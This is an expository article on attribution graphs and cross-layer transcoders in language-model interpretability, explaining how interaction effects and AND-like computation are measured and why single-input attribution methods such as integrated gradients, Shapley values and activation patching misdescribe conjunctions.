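# Conjunctive computation and interaction effects in attribution graphs

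## Features, transcoders and attribution graphs

Conjunctive computation in a neural network is computation whose result requires two or more inputs together, as an AND gate requires both of its inputs to be on. A language model that completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin" plausibly does this, since neither "Texas" nor "capital" alone determines the answer. The interaction effect is the difference between the inputs' joint effect and the sum of their separate effects. Many methods for explaining networks assign a share of the credit to each input and do not list interactions separately.

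Attribution graphs are among the methods with this problem. An attribution graph is a diagram of the steps a language model took to reach its output on a single prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), from the AI company Anthropic, describes the version now in common use. The edges in this version are simple sums and products, but understanding them requires a few facts about transformers, the kind of network behind most current language models.

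### The residual stream, attention and MLP layers

A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, its embedding. From then on every token position carries a running vector, the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its result back. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write one layer as two updates:

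x_mid = x_pre + (sum of the attention heads' outputs)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

Attribution graphs depend on the fact that the residual stream is a sum. Each layer only adds to it, so the stream's value at any depth is the embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers.

Attention heads move information between token positions. Each head computes an attention pattern, a set of weights that determine how much information the current position takes from each earlier one, and then applies a linear map to that information. MLP layers (multi-layer perceptrons) work on one position at a time. They multiply the incoming vector by a matrix, pass each resulting number (a neuron) through a nonlinear function, and multiply the result by a second matrix. The model normalises the residual stream before it enters a layer, dividing it by a measure of its size. The model then computes a logit for each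 vocabulary item by taking the dot product of the final stream with that item's vector. The logit is the raw score used to compute the item's probability of coming next.

The model's arithmetic is nonlinear in three places: the attention patterns, the normalisation denominators and the MLP neurons. An attribution graph has to handle each of them.

### From neurons to features

Most neurons respond to many unrelated things, which makes them poor units for a diagram. A common explanation is that models need to represent more concepts than they have neurons, so they spread each concept across several neurons. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in the activations. Each feature is active on few inputs and often has a meaning that people can recognize. Researchers find features by dictionary learning, which means training a second, much wider network to express the activations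 as a sum of a few directions from a large set, called the dictionary.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) reconstructs one layer's activations from a few active features. A transcoder has the same architecture, but it predicts an MLP layer's output from that layer's input. In both, every feature has an encoder vector, which determines how strongly the feature fires, and a decoder vector, which is scaled by the feature's activation and added to the output. Training penalises reconstruction error plus a measure of how much the features fire.

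Transcoders are better than SAEs for tracing computation. The path from an SAE feature before an MLP to one after it runs through the MLP's neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so the strength of the connection changes from input to input. A transcoder replaces the whole MLP, so the connection from an earlier feature to a later one at the same position is the dot product of the earlier feature's decoder vector and the later feature's encoder vector. Dunefsky and colleagues found that transcoders lose little interpretability compared with SAEs. In a blind rating of 50 random features of each kind from Pythia-410M, they judged 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features interpretable.

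Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder. Its features read from the residual stream at one layer but write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. With x the residual stream at layer ℓ, the feature activations are

a = JumpReLU(W_enc x)

where W_enc is the matrix of encoder vectors. The number that goes into JumpReLU is the feature's preactivation h, and JumpReLU(h) equals h when h is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. The predicted MLP output at a layer is then the sum of what all features at that layer and earlier ones write to it. A feature with a threshold of 2 therefore never has an activation of 1. It is silent, or it is above 2.

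Attribution graphs are shorter when transcoder features can write to multiple layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", transcoders trained separately for each layer produced a path of seven successive Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version collapsed this path into features at layer 1. The shorter graph is easier to read but may be less faithful to the model, which could be building up the Copenhagen signal layer by layer.

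Anthropic's largest cross-layer transcoders had 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. On average, 88 and 235 features were active per token, respectively. The normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5% for the 18-layer model and 21.7% for Haiku. When the researchers replaced all of the 18-layer model's MLPs with the transcoder, the most likely next token matched the original model's on about half of a set of non-trivial prompts.

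### The local replacement model

Transcoders reproduce MLP outputs imperfectly, so to explain a particular answer, the method corrects their errors on that prompt. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) describes the simpler case of one transcoder per layer. The method first runs the original model on the prompt and records all its internal values. It then replaces each MLP with its transcoder and adds an error term equal to the true MLP output minus the transcoder's prediction. Finally, it freezes the attention patterns and normalisation denominators at their recorded values, so that they count as constants.

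The result is the local replacement model. It reproduces the original model's activations and logits exactly on that prompt, because the error terms correct any difference. The error terms would be wrong for any other prompt. The transcoder replaces one of the three nonlinearities and freezing removes the other two, which leaves only the features' own activation functions. Because of the freezing, the graph includes what a head carried from one token to another but not why the head attended there.

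The exact match is also weaker evidence than it sounds. Ameisen and colleagues compare it to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point but diverges from it elsewhere. When they perturbed both models in the same way, the effects had a cosine similarity of around 0.8 one layer later, and the discrepancies grew in subsequent layers.

### Edges, with a worked example

The graph has four kinds of node: token embeddings, active features, error terms and output logits. The edge from a source feature s to a target t is

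A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t)

where a_s is the source's activation and w(s→t) is the amount by which t's preactivation rises per unit of s. In the simplest case w is the dot product of decoder and encoder already described. In general it is a sum over every linear route from one to the other, including routes through frozen attention heads and, for cross-layer features, all the layers that s writes to before t reads. Embeddings and error terms have no activation, so their edges use their own vectors directly.

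Everything between features is now linear, so the edges coming into a target add up to its preactivation. (Some transcoders have bias terms, as in the formulas that Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026), in *CLT-Forge*, use for their open-source training library. Those add a constant.)

In an invented graph, the residual stream has two dimensions, everything is at one token position, and the normalisation denominator is 1. The target feature, "say Austin", has encoder vector (1, 2) and a threshold of 0.5.

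| Source | Activation | Vector it writes, per unit | Weight w | Edge to "say Austin" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Texas" | 4 | (0.3, 0.1) | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| "capital" | 3 | (0.2, 0.1) | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Token embedding | none | (−0.1, 0.1) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Error term | none | (0.1, −0.2) | −0.3 | −0.3 |

The edges sum to 3.0. Adding the vectors first gives the same result, since the stream is (1.8, 0.6) and its dot product with (1, 2) is 3.0. This is above the threshold, so "say Austin" fires at 3.0. Suppose "say Austin" has a weight of 0.6 to the Austin logit, which makes an edge of 1.8, and "Texas" has a direct edge of 0.4 to the same logit. The logit then receives 2.2. "Texas" contributes 2.0 × 0.6 = 1.2 through "say Austin" and 0.4 directly, for a total of 1.6.

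### Ablation and the baseline

An attribution graph is a hypothesis about the model, usually tested by ablation, which means removing or replacing a component's activation and observing what changes. To ablate a transcoder feature, Hanna and Ameisen set its activation to zero, compute the resulting change in the decoder's output, and add that change to the real MLP's output while running the real model.

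Zero here is the baseline, the value that represents the input's absence. It is a natural choice for features, since each is inactive on most text, but much less so for neurons, which are seldom zero. For neurons, researchers may prefer an average value or the value from a different prompt. The edge formula also uses a zero baseline, since a_s · w is exactly how much the target's preactivation would fall if s went from its current activation to zero and nothing else changed.

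In the example, ablating "Texas" lowers the preactivation of "say Austin" from 3.0 to 1.0. The feature still fires and contributes 0.6 to the logit, but the direct edge of 0.4 disappears. The logit drops from 2.2 to 0.6, and this loss of 1.6 matches the prediction from the paths. If the threshold had been 1.5, every edge would have been the same, but the ablation would have turned off "say Austin" and lowered the logit by the full 2.2.

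Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts and compared the effect on later features with the influence that the graph assigned. The rank correlation was 0.72, which is good but leaves much unexplained. They also point out that, with attention frozen, an ablation is almost certain to confirm a direct edge, because the same linear map produces both numbers. The indirect effects further downstream are more informative.

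Setting features to zero is often too weak to change the answer, in which case experimenters push them to negative values. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, give an example from Gemma-2 2B, a small open model from Google. On a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, they multiplied the "Texas" features by −4 and set the "California" features to ten times their activation on a prompt about Oakland. The top answer switched from Austin, at 44%, to Sacramento, at 30%. This is decent evidence that the model represents the state as an intermediate step, but it is much less useful as a measure of how much "Texas" contributed, because the experiment changed two groups of features at once and took them well outside their normal range.

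### Pruning

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, so researchers prune it before studying it. The standard pruning algorithm scores each node by its influence on the output. It takes the absolute value of every edge and rescales each node's incoming edges to sum to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its rescaled edges, and a node's influence is the total strength of all paths from it to the logits, weighted by the logits' probabilities when there are several. By default, the algorithm keeps the top nodes that together account for 80% of the influence, then the top edges that account for 98% of the influence remaining after node pruning.

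In the example, "Texas" supplies 2.0 of the 3.6 units of absolute input to "say Austin", a share of 0.56. "Say Austin" supplies 0.82 of the input to the logit, and "Texas" supplies 0.18 directly. The influence of "Texas" is therefore 0.18 + 0.82 × 0.56 = 0.64. "Capital" has an influence of 0.27, the error term 0.07 and the embedding 0.02. "Say Austin" and "Texas" account for 80% of the total influence, so the default cutoff would drop "capital" from the graph.

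Ameisen and colleagues report that pruning real graphs reduces the number of nodes by a factor of about 10 and the number of edges by a factor of about 500. One graph for an acronym prompt had 236 nodes at a cut-off of 95% and 55 at the default. Between these two settings, its completeness score fell from 0.87 to 0.70. This score measures how much of the input to important nodes does not come from errors or pruned nodes.

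### Which models have attribution graphs

Most published work outside Anthropic uses circuit-tracer, an open-source library that computes, prunes and displays the graphs and runs the interventions. According to Anthropic, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski built it in the company's fellows programme, and Decode Research connected it to Neuronpedia, a website where anyone can generate a graph without writing code. The 2025 version included transcoders for Gemma-2 2B, Llama-3.2 1B and the Qwen-3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The library's PyPI page also lists GPT-OSS 20B and the Gemma-3 family from 270 million to 27 billion.

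Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026) announced in *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* that the library can now handle any model in the widely used Transformers format, given a simple mapping of its parts. However, someone still has to train transcoders for each model. Draye and colleagues needed 17 hours on eight H100 GPUs to train a cross-layer transcoder for Llama-3.2 1B, and believed theirs to be the first open-source implementation for a model of that size. Computing the graphs also takes more computing resources as dictionaries grow. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, which introduced the Gemma-3 transcoders, therefore suggests that users may want the versions with 16,000 features per layer rather than those with 262,000.

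The method has spread to other kinds of model in 2026. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the same edge formula to Gemma-3 4B with images as well as text, and *DifFRACT* (2026) extends transcoder tracing to the image generator FLUX.1. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) describes graphs for Qwen-3 1.7B that also have nodes for attention. Graphs can also be built on plain MLP neurons, and *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) compares these with graphs built on transcoder features.

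Most of the models are small, however. Hanna and Ameisen described their work on Qwen-3 models of up to 14 billion parameters as the largest study of its kind on open models. The public code for *Circuit-Diff* (2026), which compares graphs before and after an edit to a model's factual knowledge, supports only Gemma-2 2B.

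## What makes a computation conjunctive

Let f(a, b) be an output of a network, such as a logit or a feature's activation, when two inputs a and b are each on (1) or off (0). The interaction effect of the two inputs is

I = f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0)

The interaction effect of a and b is their joint effect, f(1,1) − f(0,0), minus the effect of a alone, f(1,0) − f(0,0), and the effect of b alone, f(0,1) − f(0,0). Equivalently, it is the effect of a when b is on minus the effect of a when b is off.

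The same contrast is standard in epidemiology. *A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014) illustrates it with lung cancer. The risk was 0.11% with neither smoking nor asbestos exposure, 0.95% with smoking alone, 0.67% with asbestos exposure alone and 4.50% with both. The interaction effect is 4.50 − 0.95 − 0.67 + 0.11 = 2.99 percentage points, about two thirds of the joint effect.

For simple logical functions, the values are:

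| Function | f(0,0) | f(1,0) | f(0,1) | f(1,1) | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a AND b | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| a + b | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| a OR b | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| a AND NOT b | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| a XOR b | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 |

As formulas, AND is ab, OR is a + b − ab and XOR is a + b − 2ab, so I is the coefficient of the product ab. A network can compute the first three rows using only one sum, x = a + b, and the function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. In the toy versions that Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) build in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, ReLU(x − 1) is an AND, 1 − ReLU(1 − x) is an OR, and ReLU(x) is the sum.

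OR and "a AND NOT b" have the same interaction effect, I, although b can substitute for a in the first and blocks a in the second. All four values of f are therefore worth reporting along with I.

Computing XOR, which is on when exactly one input is on, also requires knowing both inputs. But the inputs cancel each other rather than jointly turning the output on, so XOR is better treated as a separate kind of interaction. A network can build it from two conjunctions, "a AND NOT b" and "b AND NOT a".

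### Thresholds, products and gates

A k-of-n threshold outputs 1 if at least k of its n inputs are on. It is an AND when k = n and an OR when k = 1. The interaction effect of two inputs is 1 if exactly k − 2 of the other inputs are on, −1 if exactly k − 1 are, and 0 otherwise. In a 2-of-3 vote, for example, two inputs form an AND when the third is off and an OR when it is on. In a three-way AND, any two inputs have an interaction effect of 0 when the third is off, so a test of pairs can miss the conjunction. Dividends, which extend the same subtraction to larger groups, detect it.

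Multiplication is a continuous counterpart of AND. *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (Butler, Feng and Djurić, 2025) uses 3x₁x₂ as its standard example of an interaction. If the inputs rise from baselines b₁ and b₂ to x₁ and x₂, the interaction effect is 3(x₁ − b₁)(x₂ − b₂). When both baselines are zero, the interaction effect equals the whole output, as it does for AND.

Gating is a product in which one factor acts as a switch for the other, as in g·x with g between 0 and 1. Many gates still pass some of x when g is 0. In amplification, such as x(1 + g), x produces output without g, and g increases it. This function is 0 with neither input, 1 with x alone, 0 with g alone and 2 with both. Its interaction effect is 1, the same as for AND, so a positive interaction effect alone does not distinguish amplification from conjunction.

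### Co-occurrence and necessity

Two inputs can often appear together without interacting. "Doctor" and "hospital" often share a sentence, but each might add independently to a feature for medicine, in which case I is 0. Butler and colleagues distinguish interaction, which concerns how inputs behave inside a model, from correlation between the inputs. Conversely, inputs that rarely appear together can interact. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates an AND with the idiom "green hand", meaning a beginner. The two words seldom appear together, but the idiom's meaning requires both.

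Studying a feature by reading the texts on which it fires can mislead a researcher about whether its inputs interact. Epidemiologists have a method, the case-only design, that estimates interaction purely from how often two exposures occur together among people with a disease. But VanderWeele and Knol warn that it can be badly biased unless the exposures are independent in the population, and words in ordinary text are far from independent. If two inputs always occur together, no amount of text will reveal f(1,0) or f(0,1), so finding those values requires intervening on the model.

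Even an intervention may show only that an input is necessary. If f = a, then a is necessary and b is irrelevant, so I is 0. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes a less obvious case, a hypothetical circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron fires on the combination. The copied "Nobel" and the embedding of "Peace" form a true AND.

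The original embedding of "Nobel" and the head's output are also both necessary, since removing either stops the prediction. But they form a relay, in which the head only passes on what the embedding supplies. Plain ablation gives 1 with both intact and 0 otherwise, just as it would for an AND. The experimenter can avoid this mistake by holding the head's output at its normal value while removing the embedding. The model then still predicts "Prize", so the four values become 0, 0, 1 and 1, and the interaction effect is 0.

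### The output scale

Suppose a model produces a word with probability 0.01 when neither input is on, 0.1 when only one is on, and 1 when both are. The interaction effect in probability is 1 − 0.1 − 0.1 + 0.01 = 0.81. The base-10 logarithms of these probabilities are −2, −1 and 0, and the interaction effect in logarithms is 0 because each input multiplies the probability by ten whether or not the other is on.

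A zero interaction in log probability does not rule out a conjunction, though. These numbers would also arise if the word required two independent events, and each input raised the probability of a different event from 0.1 to 1. The probability that both events occur is the product of their probabilities, so its log is a sum. VanderWeele and Knol describe a disease with two stages, where each of two exposures makes a different stage more likely without affecting the other. The interaction is positive in risk and zero in log risk.

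More generally, they note that if both inputs have any effect, they must interact on at least one of these two scales. The interaction can also be positive on one scale and negative on the other. For example, smoking and asbestos interact positively on the additive scale, but together they multiply the risk by 41, which is less than 53, the product of their separate risk ratios.

This problem also arises in practice. *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests* (Costantino, Fonseca et al., 2026) reports 188 statistically significant interactions between genetic scores and sex in data from the UK Biobank, a large health study. About 23% of them stopped being significant when the researchers took the logarithm of the trait, and 46% did so under some power transformation. There is no reason to expect the same percentages in language models, but it would be surprising if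 the problem were absent.

Some interactions remain under any rescaling that preserves order. XOR's interaction remains because a raises the output when b is off and lowers it when b is on, and no such rescaling can undo that reversal. With an exact AND, the three equal values stay equal and the fourth stays higher, so I remains positive. The choice of scale matters most when each input is partly sufficient.

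The obvious scales for a model's final output are probability, log probability and log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). A word's log-odds equals its logit minus a constant, as long as the other words' logits do not change. The next table keeps the probabilities of 0.01 and 0.1 from the example and varies the probability when both inputs are on. All logarithms are natural.

| Probability with both on | I in probability | I in log probability | I in log-odds |
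|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.36 | −0.60 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.80 | −0.01 | 4.39 |
| 1 | 0.81 | 0 | infinite |

At 0.55, the inputs add in log-odds, but their interaction is substantial and positive in probability and negative in log probability. At 0.99, the interaction is strong in log-odds but almost absent in log probability.

Logits are usually the best choice for questions about mechanism. The residual stream is a sum, so a component can easily add a fixed amount to a logit, but its effect on a probability depends on everything else. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a component that adds 2 to a logit, which may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40. They prefer the difference between the logits of a right and a wrong answer because it cancels anything that raises both. However, an intervention that merely damages the model can lower the wrong answer's logit and so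 look like an improvement. Qin and colleagues use the log-odds of the correct token.

Probabilities are better for questions about behaviour, such as how often a model will give a dangerous answer. VanderWeele and Knol similarly favour differences in risk for public health decisions because these can be converted into numbers of patients. Reporting more than one scale is sensible when the right one is uncertain, as *A shape-constrained regression and wild bootstrap framework for reproducible drug synergy testing* recommends for drug combinations.

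Interaction between a transcoder feature's inputs can be measured on its preactivation or its activation. With attention and normalisation frozen, the preactivation is a sum of the feature's direct inputs, so their interaction effect on it is always 0. Any interaction between them appears only after the threshold. The activation is the more useful scale because it determines how much the feature writes to later layers. VanderWeele and Knol doubt that additive interaction reveals much about mechanism when outcomes are continuous. They have in mind biological systems whose next step is unknown, but we know that the next step in a transformer is addition.

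### The baseline

The zeros in the formula stand for a baseline, which also affects whether a computation counts as conjunctive. If both inputs of an AND gate are initially off, turning on one does nothing, and turning on both produces the output. If both are initially on, removing either input ends the output, and removing the other as well changes nothing. The loss of output is therefore an OR of the removals, with values 0, 1, 1 and 1 and an interaction effect of −1.

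The output itself still has I = 1, since swapping on and off for both inputs only reorders the terms of the formula. Swapping them for just one input reverses the sign of I. *Evaluating the Correctness of Inference Patterns Used by LLMs for Judgment* (2024) derives the same equivalence for groups of any size, showing that an OR interaction is an AND interaction once the original words and their masked replacements are swapped. In Qin and colleagues' example, "The service was terrible and the food was awful", either adjective is enough for a negative verdict, so the verdict stops being negative only if both "terrible" and "awful" are removed.

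The two starting points correspond to two common forms of activation patching, which copies activations from a run on one prompt into a run on another. As Heimersheim and Nanda explain, restoring normal activations one at a time in a corrupted run reveals both inputs of an OR but neither input of an AND. Corrupting activations one at a time in a normal run reveals both inputs of an AND but neither input of an OR. Chen and colleagues use this difference to classify connections. A connection that matters only when corrupted belongs to an AND, one that matters only when restored belongs to an OR, and one that matters both ways is additive. They checked the labels in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, by removing connections into the same component. As expected, removing two connections into an AND changed the output about as much as removing one.

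An AND can have an interaction I of zero when the baseline is an intermediate value. For example, when both baselines are 0, ReLU(a + b − 1) is 1 if both inputs are 1 and 0 if either is at its baseline, so I is 1. If each baseline is instead the input's average, such as 0.5, the output is 1 when both inputs are 1, 0.5 when only one is, and 0 when both are at their baselines, so I is 0. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that an attribution means little unless the researcher reports its baseline.

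A baseline may also hide one of the inputs to a conjunction. If an experiment compares "Nobel Peace" with prompts that change only "Nobel", then "Peace" is present in every prompt, and "Nobel" will seem to produce the effect by itself.

### Graded cases

Conjunctions can be counted directly when an output either happens or does not. Suppose 0.01, 0.1, 0.1 and 1 are now the shares of prompts on which a model gives some answer under each intervention. Input a alone is enough on 10% of prompts and b alone on 10%, so on at least 80% the answer appears with both inputs but not with either one alone. VanderWeele and Knol show that, in general, f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1), if positive, is a lower bound on the share of such cases. The bound holds here even though the interaction effect in logs is 0.

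Continuous activations require a measure of how conjunctive a computation is. A natural one is the interaction's share of the joint effect, I / (f(1,1) − f(0,0)), which is 1 for AND, 0 for a sum and −1 for OR. In one lung cancer study, VanderWeele and Knol attribute about 51% of the joint effect of smoking and a genetic variant to smoking alone, 48% to the interaction and 1% to the variant alone. Smoking therefore raises the risk even without the variant, although the interaction is large.

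The share can also mislead when separate effects cancel. If a alone adds 0.5 and b alone subtracts 0.5, the share is 1 even though each input has a sizeable effect alone. So "AND-like" should mean that the output is well above the baseline with both inputs and that each input alone changes the output only slightly. The cutoff for "slightly" is a matter of convention, so it is best to give the numbers.

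The invented "say Austin" feature from the previous section shows the range. Its preactivation is 3.0 with "Texas" and "capital", 1.8 with only "Texas", 1.0 with only "capital" and −0.2 with neither. Its activations depend on the threshold:

| Threshold | Both | "Texas" only | "Capital" only | Neither | I | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.2 | 7% |
| 1.5 | 3.0 | 1.8 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 | 40% |
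| 2.0 | 3.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 | 100% |

The feature is close to a sum at a threshold of 0.5 and is an AND at 2.0. At 1.5, "Texas" acts as a gate, so "capital" contributes only when "Texas" is present, but "Texas" alone produces 60% of the activation that the two produce together. I would not count this as AND-like under the definition above, even though "Texas" is necessary and the interaction effect is well above zero.

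The same unit can also be an AND on one prompt and much closer to a sum on another, depending on how strong its inputs are. With a baseline of 0, ReLU(a + b − 1) outputs 0 when both inputs are 0.4 and is an exact AND when both are 1. When both are 2, it outputs 3, compared with 1 for either input alone, so the interaction's share of the output falls to a third.

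## How single-input credit misdescribes an AND

When a and b can only be 0 or 1, ReLU(a + b − 1) is an exact AND and min(1, a + b) is an OR. Both functions, like the average (a + b)/2, output 0 when both inputs are 0 and 1 when both are 1. The three differ only when exactly one input is 1, where the AND outputs 0, the average 1/2 and the OR 1.

The contrast between AND and OR comes from Heimersheim and Nanda, who used it in 2024 to explain what activation patching can and cannot find. The three functions also show what first-order methods, which give one number per input, leave out. This table lists the scores of a and b when both are on and the baseline is (0, 0):

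| Method | AND | Average | OR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 1, 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | 0, 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Shapley values | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Effect of removing the input | 1, 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | 0, 0 |
| Effect of restoring the input | 0, 0 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1, 1 |

Integrated gradients and Shapley values, two of the most widely used methods, give the same answer for all three functions.

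### Gradient times input

The gradient is the slope of the output with respect to each input. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes the product of an input's slope and its value as a first-order Taylor approximation of the effect of setting that input to zero. This approximation treats the slope as constant between the input's current value and zero. The edges of an attribution graph are scores of this kind, with the target feature's preactivation as the output and the weight w as the slope.

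At (1, 1), the sum inside the AND's ReLU is positive (it equals 1), so the output near this point is a + b − 1, which has a slope of 1 in each input. The average has a slope of 1/2 everywhere. For the OR, a + b is 2, which is above the cap of 1, so small changes to either input don't change the output and both scores are 0.

The AND's scores sum to 2 although its output is 1, because gradient times input counts the two positive terms in 1 + 1 − 1 but not the bias of −1. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) gives a similar example with one input x and a bias of −10. When x is slightly above 10, the output is close to 0, but x gets a score of slightly more than 10 and the bias gets −10. When x is slightly below 10, both scores are 0.

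This can make a barely active AND look strongly driven by its inputs. If a and b are both 0.6, the output of ReLU(a + b − 1) is 0.2, but each input's score is 0.6. Removing either input would lower the output by only 0.2, since ReLU's output cannot fall below zero.

At (1, 1), however, the scores equal the removal effects exactly, because each of the three functions changes linearly as a goes from on to off while b stays on. The AND's scores also sum to 2 because removing either input eliminates the whole output, so adding the two effects counts that output twice.

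### Integrated gradients and Shapley values

A score of 0 for both inputs of an OR is clearly unsatisfactory, since together they produce the whole output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, avoid this by averaging the slope along a straight line from the baseline to the input. For an input x, a baseline x′ and a function F, the integrated gradient of input i is

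IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Here the line runs through the points (α, α) as α goes from 0 to 1. The sum inside the AND's ReLU is 2α − 1, so the slope in each input is 0 for the first half of the line and 1 for the second half, with a mean of 1/2. The OR reaches its cap when 2α = 1, so its slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, and the mean is again 1/2. The average has a slope of 1/2 throughout. The three functions have different slopes along the line, but the integral keeps only the mean slope, which is 1/2 for all of them.

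Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a group's earnings among its members. Let v(S) be the output when only the coalition S of inputs is present. With n inputs, the Shapley value of input i is

φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum is over all coalitions that do not include i. This is equivalent to adding the inputs one at a time in a random order and finding how much i raises the output on average when it joins.

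Two inputs can be added in only two orders. In the AND, the first input added contributes 0 and the second contributes 1, so each input averages 1/2 across the two orders. In the OR, the first contributes 1 and the second contributes 0, so each input again averages 1/2. When the output is the average of the two inputs, each contributes 1/2 in either position.

The methods agree because they share two properties. Completeness means that the scores sum to the output minus the baseline output, which is 1 in all three cases. Symmetry means that interchangeable inputs with equal values get equal scores. Any method with both properties must give each input 1/2 here.

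The problem grows with the number of inputs. In presenting Shapley's uniqueness proof, Sarpong and Commey show that each input of an n-way AND gets 1/n of the credit. With ten inputs, each gets 0.1, as it would if the function were the average of all ten. But removing one input takes the AND from 1 to 0, while the average would fall by only 0.1. A researcher who ignored all scores below 0.2 would discard all ten inputs to the AND, even though each one is essential.

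Some first-order methods fall between these cases. LIME masks random subsets of the inputs and fits a linear model to the resulting outputs. Delaunay (2026) explains in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* that LIME gives more weight to subsets close to the original input. If it weighted all four combinations of a and b equally, the coefficients would be 1/2 and 1/2 for all three functions, and only the intercepts would differ (−1/4 for the AND, 0 for the average and 1/4 for the OR). If it used only the full input and the two cases with one input missing, the coefficients would be 1 and 1 for the AND and 0 and 0 for the OR, the same as with gradient times input. Whether an AND looks different from an average therefore depends partly on the width of the weighting, which users may never check.

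### Noising and denoising

The effect of removing a is f(1,1) − f(0,1), and the effect of restoring it is f(1,0) − f(0,0). For the AND, the effects are 1 − 0 = 1 and 0 − 0 = 0. For the average, they are 1 − 1/2 and 1/2 − 0, both 1/2. For the OR, they are 1 − 1 = 0 and 1 − 0 = 1.

The interaction effect I is the removal effect minus the restoration effect. With two inputs, the Shapley value is the mean of these two effects, so it cannot show how far apart they are.

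In activation patching, removal corresponds to noising, which puts corrupted activations into a clean run. Restoration corresponds to denoising, which puts clean activations into a corrupted run. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), a drop in performance under noising indicates that a component is necessary, and a recovery under denoising indicates that it is sufficient.

Noising finds both inputs of an AND, while denoising finds neither. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) attributes this to the inputs' starting values, which are 1 under noising and 0 under denoising. Changing either input from 1 to 0 changes the output to 0, but changing only one from 0 to 1 leaves the output at 0 because the other input is still 0.

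Heimersheim and Nanda's hypothetical "Nobel Peace Prize" circuit shows how misleading single-input credit can be. Noising identifies both words' embeddings, the head that copies "Nobel", and the neuron that detects the combination. Denoising one component at a time identifies only the neuron. The neuron's clean activation already reflects both clean inputs, so restoring it supplies the result of the AND without showing that an AND produced it. Denoising works if the experimenter restores the path from "Nobel" to the head and the path from "Peace" to the neuron together, but the experimenter must know which pair to try.

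Automated circuit searches have the same difficulty. Chen and colleagues found that methods that estimate patching effects from gradients miss both inputs of an AND under denoising, because these methods measure the slope in the corrupted run, where the AND is flat.

Greedy searches test connections one by one, so the input they credit in an AND can depend on the order of testing. Suppose a search restores a first. The output doesn't change, so the search marks a as unimportant but leaves it restored. Restoring b then completes the AND, so the search marks only b as important. Testing b first would reverse the result. Running both noising and denoising avoids this error.

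Noising, by contrast, underrates components that have substitutes. Heimersheim and Nanda describe "backup heads" that become active when researchers disable the attention head that normally does a task. In one study they cite, the backup made up for about 70% of the loss, so noising would have shown only about 30% of the original head's contribution. This is an imperfect OR, and they expect that noising will usually still detect the original head.

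The output scale can also hide redundancy. In an illustration from Delaunay, removing one of two redundant cues lowers a prediction's log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8, but its probability falls only from 0.989 to 0.943. Delaunay tested Shapley-based methods on language models that return probabilities for a fixed set of answers, using decision rules with known logic. When probabilities were close to 0 or 1, using log-odds instead of probabilities recovered OR interactions more reliably but did worse on ANDs.

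Some evidence suggests that necessity and sufficiency also diverge in the decisions of current language models. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) ranked the three features that a model cited in explaining a decision, both by how likely altering each one was to change the decision and by how likely retaining it was to preserve the decision. The mean correlation between the two rankings ranged from 0.18 to 0.35 when models recommended an advisor and from 0.38 to 0.87 when they monitored prompts.

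The low correlations are only weak evidence of conjunctions inside the models. The two rankings would be the same if the features added up and the researchers measured the sum directly. But noise can easily change a ranking of three items, and a yes-or-no decision introduces a threshold even when the evidence behind it is additive. The low correlations are still a reason to measure both quantities.

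### Is an equal split fair?

Defenders of these methods can reply that splitting the credit equally is fair, because neither input of an AND contributes more than the other. On this view, the mistake is to read the shares as a description of the mechanism.

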